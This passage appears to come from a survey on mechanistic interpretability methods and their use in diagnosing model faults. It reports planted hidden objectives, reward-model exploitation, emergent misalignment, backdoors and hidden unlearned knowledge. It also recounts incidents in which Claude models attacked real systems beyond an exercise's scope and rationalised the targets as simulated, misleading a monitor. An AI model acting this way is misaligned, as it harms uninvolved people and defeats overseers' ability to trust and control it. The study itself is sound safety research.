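The first factor, $a$, is the average size of the network's response to a nudge along $v$. The other two lie between 0 and 1. $\rho_\tau$ is high when the response stays steady over the following tokens, and $\rho_c$ is high when the same nudge has the same effect in different contexts. A direction can therefore have a large effect on every prompt and still barely show up in the lens, if that effect depends on the surrounding text. This is a concern for anyone investigating wrong refusals, because how "kill" should affect the answer depends on the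 words around it.

Even a clear readout has the same limit as a probe, since the network may not use the information it reveals. Gurnee and colleagues demonstrated this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish with one of four kinds of task: name the language, answer a question that depends on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switches language partway. "Spanish" appeared in the lens in all four. When the team swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one while the model was running, the model named the language as French and changed its famous author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence that the team had inserted. The results were similar across eight passages.

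A word's absence from the lens readout also doesn't prove that the model isn't using the concept. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right column, even though no numbers appeared in the readout. Numbers appeared only when a question called for a count. So a developer who didn't find "dangerous" in the readout for the refused sentiment request couldn't conclude that danger had nothing to do with the refusal.

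### Changing a state to test the guess

The simplest intervention is ablation, removing something to see whether the behaviour persists. A researcher can set an attention head's output to zero, or to its average over many prompts. The average is usually safer, because later layers may never receive a zero in normal use and may fail for that reason alone. To remove a single direction $v$ from a vector $h$, the researcher subtracts $(h\cdot v)\,v$. If the refusal disappears, the removed part contributed to it. If the refusal persists, the part may still have contributed, because another part may be able to do the same work.

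Activation patching is more specific because the researcher substitutes an activation from another prompt. It takes three runs. In the source run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt and the researcher saves its activations. In the target run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt. The patched run repeats the target run, except that the researcher overwrites the activation at a chosen layer and position with one saved from the source run. In the example from *PatchLens*, copying the layer-20 state from "Tower" into the Colosseum prompt at the same layer was enough to change the answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

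To measure smaller effects, researchers compare scores. Let

$$D = \mathrm{score}(\text{Paris}) - \mathrm{score}(\text{Rome})$$

and suppose, with invented numbers, that $D$ is $+4$ in the source run, $-3$ in the target run and $+2.6$ in the patched run. The normalised effect is the share of the gap that the patch closed:

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{source}}-D_{\text{target}}}=\frac{2.6-(-3)}{4-(-3)}=\frac{5.6}{7}=0.8$$

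A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the full preference for Paris. Values can also fall below 0 or above 1.

An effect of 0.8 supports only the claim that, for these two prompts, the activation at this layer and position carried enough information to move the model most of the way from Rome to Paris. It doesn't show what that information was. The activation might have contained "Paris", "France" or simply "Eiffel Tower", with later layers working out the rest. The result also doesn't show that a patch would work only here, or that the model recalls the location of Big Ben in the same way. The measure covers only the two words in the formula. $D$ would rise if the patch merely made "Rome" less likely, and the model's top answer could be "France" both before and after the patch.

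Researchers therefore repeat the patch at every layer and position and arrange the effects in a grid. For a ten-token prompt in a 32-layer model, that takes 320 patched runs. The interesting cells lie between two predictable extremes. Patching before the landmark's name changes nothing, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the two runs have identical activations up to that point. Patching the last position after the last layer always gives an effect of 1, because it copies the source's answer.

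Suppose the effect is high at the landmark's last token through layer 20, then fades there and appears at the last word of the prompt from layer 25. Information about the landmark's location probably moved between those two positions in layers 20 to 25, and the researcher can patch single attention heads in that range to find which ones moved it. The researcher also has to decide which positions in the two prompts correspond, because the prompts may differ in length. Lincroft and colleagues mention, for example, that "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

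Repeating the sweep on more pairs of prompts tests whether the finding is general. If the same layers and heads matter for fifty pairs of landmarks, they are plausibly part of how the model recalls locations. Rewording the questions would test this further. A developer could pair the refused sentiment request with a nearly identical prompt that the model answers, with "love" in place of "kill". $D$ would then be the score of "Sorry" minus the score of the first word of a normal answer.

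Steering doesn't need a second run. The researcher picks a direction $v$ and adds some amount of it to the activations while the model is running:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens whatever $v$ represents, and a negative one weakens it. The direction $v$ can come from a lens, a probe or a sparse autoencoder. Because the researcher also chooses $\alpha$, steering is weaker evidence than it looks. A large enough $|\alpha|$ will change almost any output and can put the network in a state that no real prompt would produce. Steering shows that a direction *can* influence the behaviour, but doesn't establish that the direction was responsible for it.

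Exchanging two directions, as in the Spanish test, partly avoids this problem because the amounts come from the activation itself. The researcher measures how much of each direction is present and swaps the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged. When Gurnee and colleagues exchanged "spider" for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They then tested 50 factual questions with an unstated middle step, exchanging the middle concept for another of its kind. The answer matching the new concept ranked first 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

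To test whether the "spider" direction simply contains a bit of "8", the team exchanged the answers directly. Exchanging the middle concept took effect noticeably earlier in the network, so the model seems to find the animal first and the number afterwards, at least on the questions where the exchange worked. In a related experiment, most of the failures came where the original concept barely appeared in the lens, perhaps because the network had represented it in a form that the lens couldn't read.

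### Attribution graphs

Patching requires a researcher to choose the right comparison and then test one location after another. An attribution graph starts from a single prompt and traces many of the steps behind the answer at once. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024.

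They first replace the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, the readable substitute described earlier. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features. In an 18-layer test model, the version with transcoder features chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest cases. To study one prompt, the team therefore adds back the error that the transcoder leaves at each layer, and holds the attention proportions and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The outputs then match exactly on that prompt, although the computation that produces them may still differ.

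These fixed values also make the effects between features linear. The direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up the strengths of all the direct routes between them. The target's total input, before its threshold, is the sum of these effects. To take invented numbers again, a "Texas" feature with an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.4 contributes 2 to a feature that favours the word "Austin". If the total input is 2.5, "Texas" accounts for most of it. The features and effects together form the graph.

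Even for a short prompt, the graph can have millions of connections, so the next step is pruning. The team takes the absolute value of each effect and rescales the effects arriving at each node so that they sum to one. Call the resulting matrix $M$. Its square gives the strength of two-step paths, its cube that of three-step paths, and so on, which makes the total influence along all paths

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I-M)^{-1} - I$$

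The researchers keep the nodes and connections that most influence the answer. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph accounts for. Then they sort the remaining features by hand into groups with similar roles. For example, several features that respond to the word "digital" may all matter on one prompt only because the word starts with D. Finally, they change whole groups in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

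The best-known example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while "capital" features activated features that favour naming a capital. The "Texas" features and the capital-naming features both fed into features for saying "Austin". This suggests that Haiku did not simply recall a memorised answer, although the graph also contained a direct positive connection from "Dallas" to "Austin". The neuron circuits for the same question in Llama, described earlier, have a similar two-step structure.

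Lindsey and colleagues tested the groups in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, activity in the "Texas" group fell, the "say a capital" group barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model stopped naming capitals. They then made the corresponding graph for Oakland and substituted its "California" features for the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with a place that wasn't a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention, which suggests that the circuit fits such places less well.

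It helps that the team settled its labels and groups before measuring what the interventions did. But the intervention method holds the earlier layers fixed up to a chosen point, and within that range the effects on other features are certain to match the graph. The changes in the final answer are much better evidence, and Lindsey and colleagues give them the most weight. For pairs of features more generally, Ameisen and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence in a graph and the effect of removing the earlier feature. That is good enough for finding candidate connections, but a developer would still want to test each one before relying on it.

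### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from this method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they selected the published cases because they had found something interesting in them. Even in those cases, the explanations cover only a small fraction of what the model computed. A trained person could often spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually had the overall picture within one to two hours, before testing it. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort even for prompts of tens of words. Tracing a refusal deep in a long conversation would take much more work.

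Attention is the largest gap in these graphs, as it is in lists of neurons. The method holds the attention proportions fixed, so a graph can show what information moved between positions but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt". The model completes the name, but the graph shows only that "Sally" occurred earlier. It does not show how the network found the right earlier word, because that happened in the attention layers. Graphs for multiple-choice questions have the same problem.

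The leftover error can be just as damaging. In one test, the model refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, which have no readable meaning and no inputs of their own, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to anything in the request. Transcoders learn from ordinary text, so they probably do worst on odd inputs like this one.

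The graphs also leave out inactive features, and sometimes a behaviour depends on a feature being inactive. Haiku tends by default to decline questions it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress that tendency. To explain why the model made something up, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" features stayed off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts with a known and an unknown name, so a well-chosen pair of prompts was again necessary.

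### Automating the investigation

In May 2025, Anthropic released software that generates attribution graphs for popular open-weight models, with a web interface on Neuronpedia (Anthropic, 2025). Anyone could now make a graph, but a person still had to interpret it, and sorting its nodes into groups was the slow part.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated both the sorting and the labelling. For each neuron in a circuit, the system calculates which prompt tokens drove it and which possible answers it favoured, then groups neurons that are alike in both respects. A person still has to choose the number of groups. One language model proposes descriptions for each group, a second predicts the group's behaviour from each description alone, and the system keeps the descriptions that give the best predictions. On the state-capital questions in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the automatic labels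 predicted what drives each group about as well as human labels did (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78) and predicted the group's effect on the output better (0.81 against 0.65). The system also found groups of neurons behind a jailbreak that drew harmful medical advice from the model, and the team could use those groups to steer the model.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had surprising success with an even simpler method. They gave GPT-5 mini a list of feature descriptions from Gemma-2-2B and asked it to sort them into groups. In 97 of 100 questions about capital cities, it found a group for the unstated state or country, and strengthening or suppressing that group changed the probability of the right answer as expected. Sorting the features in one graph costs about 5 to 60 cents and replaces an hour or two of a researcher's work. But the method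 ignores each feature's position and its connections to the others, and on arithmetic the labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew about.

At that price, researchers don't need to choose in advance which prompts to graph. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia and had GPT-5.4 pick out ten for people to inspect. Two of the ten were interesting. In one, the text said that a highway begins to follow "the North", and features for rivers were active before the text had mentioned water. The model went on to write about a fork of the Flathead River. The yield was low, though cheap, and GPT-5.4 may well have passed over other interesting graphs.

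Other systems also choose the experiments. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that could apply the logit lens, inspect attention and patch activations using its own prompts. They gave it circuits from six published studies and asked it what each component did. It averaged about 14 tool calls per component, and its explanations matched the experts' fairly well. But designing its own experiments gained the agent very little, because a much simpler system, in which the same model read one fixed batch of results and answered in a single pass, did about as well.

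The comparison with experts was a doubtful test because the model showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published circuits and could guess some others from superficial clues. The experts were also sometimes wrong. One study had labelled an attention head in a small model as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts the head attended most to that token only 42% of the time.

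In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided memorised answers by using 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. The correct role of each component is therefore known. Their agent observes a component, proposes a role, tests it by intervention, and revises the proposal if the test contradicts it. The best models assigned 79% of components to the correct one of five broad roles and correctly described 83% of the overall tasks. Detailed descriptions of single components were much weaker, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1.

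The stronger models' first guesses usually fitted what they had observed. Agents more often failed later, by planning an incomplete test, writing code that didn't run properly, or never settling on an answer. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Newer models will probably make fewer coding errors. An incomplete test is harder to notice, because the agent can still give a wrong explanation confidently. The agent also did reasonably well on a naturally trained model. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, it correctly explained 8 of 10 components in a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, although it might have read the published analysis.

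In both of these studies, people had already located the circuit. A developer investigating a complaint about a refusal starts with only a prompt and an unwanted answer. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a system that automates more of the process. A person supplies a topic, and separate agents propose hypotheses, run experiments from a library of 32 interpretability methods, and check that every reported result comes from an experiment that finished. Flawed hypotheses go back to the agent that proposed them, and faulty experiments to the one that ran them. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents an agent that looks for unknown features as well as explaining known ones, which is useful when nobody has a hypothesis to test yet.

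## Does looking inside help developers find what went wrong?

Even when a developer can trace an answer to particular heads, neurons or features, searching the training data or asking the model a well-chosen question may uncover the same fault, usually with less effort. The most useful cases are therefore those where investigators compared looking inside the model with these other methods, or at least reported which evidence led them to which conclusion.

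Such comparisons are easiest to score when someone knows the right answer. Researchers therefore train a model to have a particular fault, then ask people who haven't been told what the fault is to find it. They call the trained model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology labs.

### A fault planted for auditors

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, March 2025) describes the best-known exercise of this kind. Developers often train an assistant against a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of a human rater. Reward models have blind spots, and an assistant can learn to exploit them. The team invented 52 such blind spots, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and trained a Claude model on documents that described them as established findings. They then trained it to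 exploit most of them. It also exploited the rest, so it had apparently learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly. Further training made it unwilling to admit this.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had acquired its habits. Three had the weights and the training data, and could use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies. The first three teams all found the objective, the fastest in about 90 minutes, and the fourth failed.

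The winning teams had two advantages over the fourth, the SAEs and the training data, and the data probably helped more. It included documents that explicitly described the invented blind spots. Auditors could find these documents with an ordinary search, or they could use an SAE to note which features were active when the model behaved oddly and then read the training texts that activated the same features. An SAE used this way is partly a search engine for training documents, which helps a developer who has the data but doesn't know what to search for.

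Marks and colleagues separated the techniques better in a follow-up, in which the investigators already knew the answer. They found that SAE features could point to the objective even without the training data. So could having the model write the user's side of a conversation, a method that uses no activations. In that role, the model revealed things about the blind spots that it would not reveal as the assistant. This method needs more control over the prompt's format than most public interfaces allow. The game involved only one model and four teams, too few to estimate how often access to internals would determine whether a team succeeds.

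A newer tool makes auditors less dependent on training data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The first copy describes an activation vector in ordinary prose, which gives an auditor a paragraph to read instead of a list of features. The second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

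Agents with this tool outperformed the baselines on an automated test that required them to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish, and some succeeded without the training data. In Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool also revealed cases in which the model apparently believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Reading the model's output would probably have missed these cases, and the team supported the findings with independent methods. But the training never directly rewards descriptions for being true or even readable. A fluent description can include details that the activation doesn't support, so auditors have to treat it as a lead.

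### Faults that arrive with fine-tuning

The auditing game's fault was elaborate and deliberate, but developers more often cause faults by accident, when fine-tuning a model for one purpose also changes it in other ways. In an extreme example reported in early 2025, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and said that AI should enslave humans. They named the effect emergent misalignment.

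In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause of emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on wrong answers in narrow fields, such as bad health or legal advice, and got the same broad misalignment. They then used an SAE to compare each model's activations on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features that had become more active. A feature can become more active without causing the misalignment, so they steered the model with each of the top-ranked features in turn and measured how misaligned its answers became.

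The texts that most strongly activated one feature were largely quotations from morally dubious characters, and the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models improved their answers. This diagnosis is more useful than "the bad data made the model bad" because it suggests that the model had already learned from ordinary text to imitate such characters, and that narrow training on wrong answers made it do so more widely. A developer could not easily have guessed this from the fine-tuning data, which contained no such characters.

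Black-box evidence supported the same conclusion, though. When the team trained a reasoning model to give wrong answers, its written reasoning sometimes referred to taking on a "bad boy persona", so anyone reading the transcripts would have had the main idea without an SAE. The feature could also serve as a warning. It became more active in some models when only 5% of their fine-tuning data was wrong, while the team's behavioural test still found no misalignment. A test with a fixed set of questions can miss a small change that already shows in a model's activations.

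The first step of this method has a weakness. It picks out features that became more active, and a feature can become much more active without affecting the answer. It also needs a copy of the model from before the fault appeared. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers published a remedy for both problems, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They took pairs of answers to the same prompt, one good and one bad, and estimated how much each feature had contributed to the model producing each answer. The estimate is roughly

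$$A_i = f_i\,(d_i \cdot g)$$

where $f_i$ is the feature's activation, $d_i$ is its direction, and $g$ is the gradient, which measures how the answer's probability responds to a tiny change in the activations. A feature that is very active scores near zero if its direction has no bearing on the answer. Subtracting the average score on good answers from the average on bad ones leaves the features that favour the bad answers in particular.

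The researchers compared two ways of choosing SAE features, by attribution and by activity, in a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and in a model that tended to validate users' beliefs when it shouldn't. Steering with the features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour more. In both cases the top feature was the same and was associated with provocative language. This could mean that the two problems have a common cause, which developers would want to know before trying to fix them separately. It could also mean only that the feature strongly affects the tone of answers. The researchers didn't test whether someone reading the bad answers carefully would have noticed the provocative tone without SAE features.

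### What neurons offer an auditor

Both OpenAI studies needed an SAE. Renewed interest in neurons as units of explanation raised the possibility of doing without one, and Shone and Dunlap tried this on several safety tasks in open-weight models. They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to pick relevant neurons, based on the passages that activated each neuron most, automated descriptions of it, and the words its output favoured. Nobody had to train a dictionary or label any examples.

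The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors. A classifier is therefore probably the better choice for a developer who already has labelled examples of a fault. Neurons look more attractive when a new kind of complaint arrives and there are no examples to train on.

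Fine-grained explanations may be most useful for comparing a fine-tuned model with its base version. Each neuron in the fine-tuned model has an exact counterpart in the base model, so an auditor can compare the models neuron by neuron. Shone and Dunlap did this for three kinds of planted fault: backdoors, where a behaviour appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger; emergent misalignment; and subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs seem unrelated to it. In each case they looked for the neurons behind the trained behaviour, and they built auditing methods that find the behaviour from the weights.

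Looking inside a model has an advantage over testing it from outside when the problem is a backdoor. A tester who doesn't know the trigger may send thousands of prompts and see nothing wrong, but the changed weights are there even if nobody has found the trigger. Fine-tuning also reuses the functions neurons acquired in earlier training, which helps auditors. If a neuron has kept its function and is only used more, an auditor can still use the base model's description of it.

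Shone and Dunlap's last case concerns unlearning, in which developers try to make a model forget hazardous knowledge and then test it with questions on the subject. A low score can mean that the model has lost the knowledge, or that it still has the knowledge but no longer produces it on the test. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly released models that had undergone unlearning of hazardous cybersecurity material. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped show how. In those cases, the benchmark score alone would have misled a developer. This is probably the clearest case so far in which internal evidence corrects a black-box result, though it concerns one subject area.

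### Are planted faults too easy to find?

Nearly all the successes so far come from models that researchers had fine-tuned for the purpose, and such models may be unusually easy to read. Minder, Dumas and colleagues tested this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) by giving random, unrelated text to models fine-tuned on one narrow subject. Even on the first few words, the activations differed from the base model's in a consistent direction. When the team amplified that difference and added it to the activations, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data. An agent that could see these traces identified the fine-tuning subject much better than agents that could only prompt the model.

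A model fine-tuned on cooking may represent something about cooking even while it processes a sentence about tax. A fault that developed slowly during ordinary training, among billions of other texts, would not obviously leave such a trace. The team suspected overfitting, and found that mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the traces. Researchers can use this method to make their model organisms harder to diagnose. But results from models trained without it, including many of those used to test interpretability tools, may exaggerate how well the tools would work on a natural fault.

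How easily a fault can be found also depends on how researchers planted it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour for their benchmark *AuditBench* (2026), and had an AI agent investigate them with different sets of tools. Models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations. Training for the 2025 auditing game began with synthetic documents, so its teams may have had a relatively easy model to audit.

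*AuditBench* also compared tools directly. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, especially those that had another model write a wide variety of prompts for the target. Some tools that worked well on their own didn't help once the agent had to decide when to use them and how to interpret the results. This is rather discouraging for white-box methods, although it may reflect the limits of early 2026 agents as much as those of the tools. Later that year, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got better results with descriptions in plain prose.

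### What investigators used after real incidents

Natural faults are the better test, but someone has to discover them first. Several came to light in 2026. Claude models had broken into real outside systems during Anthropic's pre-release cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. Anthropic's assessment covers four incidents involving four models, three of them in depth. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no intended solution within its limits.

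The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar case in July, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the exercise. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

The investigators mainly wanted to know what the models had believed. Mythos 5, which was also the model in the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. If it believed this, the main fault was in how the exercise was set up, but the fault was also in the model if it had reason to know better. Anthropic at first accepted the written reasoning and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later withdrew that judgement and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

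#### Evidence from reruns and questions

Anthropic changed its assessment mostly because of what it found by rerunning the model. The investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies classified 79% of it as probably real. In its original reasoning, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% and did not address whether it was real in 27%. So the model could recognise the evidence as real, but the context of the task had biased its interpretation.

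The investigators also returned to chosen points in the transcript, edited what the model had just seen, and let it continue. In one set of reruns, they added stronger evidence that the system was real just before the model committed to its most harmful plan. The share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and in 22% of those reruns the model still looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

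A third set of reruns tested whether the model kept going because it had already started. A reminder to stay within the task's limits stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before the model's next turn, and 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns came in between. This is useful to developers because it shows that an instruction can lose much of its effect within a few steps, a weakness they can test for in other models.

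These experiments follow the same logic as activation patching, except that the investigator changes a passage of text instead of the model's activations. The resulting explanation is coarser and doesn't show which parts of the network responded to the passage, but anyone can understand what the investigator changed. The experiments had practical limits, because another Claude model had to invent the responses of outside systems in the longer reruns, and the reruns began partway through a transcript in which the model under study might already have been misbehaving.

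Asking the model questions gave less stable evidence. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when it was told that operators wouldn't read the reply. The question's wording also affected the answers. When the model admitted that harm was possible and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled down its actions only 7% of the time. Because a follow-up question could reverse them, these answers are poor evidence of what the model believed before anyone asked.

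#### Evidence from activations

Anthropic used activations to check whether Mythos 5 represented uncertainty that it didn't express in writing. It used two tools, the natural language autoencoder and the template lens. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average of the activations that precede a given word in a large body of text. If the activation is close to the average for "perhaps", the model may be representing uncertainty even though it writes something confident.

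Both tools gave slight signs of this. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, the template lens found words of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched control text. Of 234 actions in which the model referred to a simulation, 44 (19%) had a prose description that described something as real, although nothing in the surrounding text suggested this. Descriptions of the model's answers to later questions also sometimes mentioned rationalising, and the mention was stable in 103 of 2,430 answers (about 4%).

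Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive, which seems right. The difference of 3.4 percentage points is small. The investigators also point out that the signs of rationalising, such as the description "building a justification for continuing", may just summarise the text, because in those answers the model was arguing that its situation was simulated. Both tools read activations without changing them, so neither result is a mechanistic explanation in the strict sense.

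The second of the three incidents, which involved an internal research model, gave a cleaner comparison. The investigators asked the model whether it would continue if it knew its target was real. In 210 answers, it said it would not but then carried on with the task. The prose descriptions showed stable signs of rationalising in 10 of these answers. They showed no reliable signal in the answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This control makes the result more credible, but 10 answers is a small sample. In the model's reasoning during the incident itself, the same methods found such signs at only one point and no other evidence of hidden doubts.

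Reruns were again more informative. The model had eventually recognised that a company was real and stopped its attack, but when the investigators replayed ten further actions from that point, it de-escalated in only 5.5% of the reruns. When they began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, it de-escalated every time. When they changed the original instructions to let the model end a broken task without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of discovering that its assigned target had stopped working. A developer could act on that last result immediately, without knowing anything about the model's internals.

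In the third case, Claude Opus 4.7's written reasoning showed the fault fairly openly, so there was little left to learn from its activations. The model recognised that its target was a real company, assumed without checking that the company was part of the exercise, and went ahead with the attack. In reruns with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

Anthropic's investigators still say they trust written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. They are less certain about reruns and interpretability results, which depend more on details of the method. But written reasoning also misled the investigators in July. Of the three incidents, Anthropic's new offline monitors would have missed only the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning also misled the monitor into classifying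 the environment as simulated.

#### The parallel British investigation

In its first report on the incident, AISI was not yet certain when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world. On 23 October, AISI published a fuller study and Anthropic published a separate analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which examined the nine of 43 test runs in which Mythos 5 had gone beyond the exercise.

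*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) relied mostly on the model's written reasoning, its answers to questions, and reruns in a simulated environment. Models on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The AISI team edited that summary to add up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person unconnected with the exercise. With about four added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every rerun. When the summary had a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 reruns.

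The team also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the person was real. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the person was an AI agent, although many human programmers have such files. All the invalid arguments the team observed favoured the conclusion that the person was simulated, and Mythos 5 used more of them than less capable Claude models did. The team concluded that Mythos 5 was probably engaging in motivated reasoning, which is a reasonable inference from text alone because the errors all supported the same conclusion.

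Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning and answers both come from the model under investigation, so it is unclear how to verify them. They also say they could not have understood the incident without the written reasoning. Activations would offer a different source of evidence, and they seem well suited to a question the team could not answer, which is whether newer Claude models are better behaved than Mythos 5 or better at recognising a test. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to carry out an unauthorised attack 60% of the time, while the newer models did so 1% of the time or less. But the newer models also suspected far more often that they were taking an alignment test, which Mythos 5 raised as a possibility in only 2% of its runs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already used activations to find unspoken suspicions of this kind in Opus 4.6.

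Neither organisation fully established where the fault came from. Anthropic found biased reasoning in some of its training records, but the rate didn't rise during training, and the company could not identify a single root cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded finishing the task too heavily, but they had no access to the training process and call their evidence relatively indirect.

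## Does finding the cause let a developer fix it?

Even after a developer traces the refusal of the sentiment request to a particular part of the network, the user can't get an answer. The usual plan is to find the responsible part, change it, and end up with a better model, which the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes in its title. The plan rests on three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

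- *Reading*: the activations contain the information that the request is harmless. A probe can show this.
- *Use*: the model's answer depends on that information. To show this, someone has to change the information and see the answer change.
- *Repair*: some change makes the model answer this request and others like it, and does no harm elsewhere. To show this, someone has to test reworded requests, requests the model should still refuse, and unrelated tasks.

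Evidence for reading is the cheapest to get, and it is easy to mistake it for evidence of the other two.

### Editing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried locating and then editing single facts. They located a fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that uses noise instead of a second prompt. In one example, a model given "The Space Needle is in the city of" assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.92. Adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" lowers that probability to 0.001. The researchers then repeat the noisy run, restore the original activations at one position and a few neighbouring layers, and measure how much of the probability returns. On average, the largest effects came from MLP layers in the early and middle part of the network, at the last token of the subject's name.

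The team's editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes the last weight matrix $W$ of one such MLP. It treats the matrix as a memory that returns a stored value for each key. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a different kind of network, sets out the steps. To make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the developer records the vector that enters $W$ at the end of "Eiffel Tower" and calls it the key $k_*$. The developer then searches for an output $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Rome", and adds a correction $\Delta$ to $W$ so that $(W+\Delta)k_* \approx v_*$. The simplest correction that does this is

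$$\Delta=\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,k_*^\top}{k_*^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying $\Delta$ by $k_*$ gives exactly the missing amount, $v_*-Wk_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by that amount times $(k_*\cdot k)/(k_*\cdot k_*)$, which is zero if the two keys are at right angles. So the edit should mostly leave other subjects alone. (ROME's own formula also uses statistics about typical keys, to disturb common ones less.)

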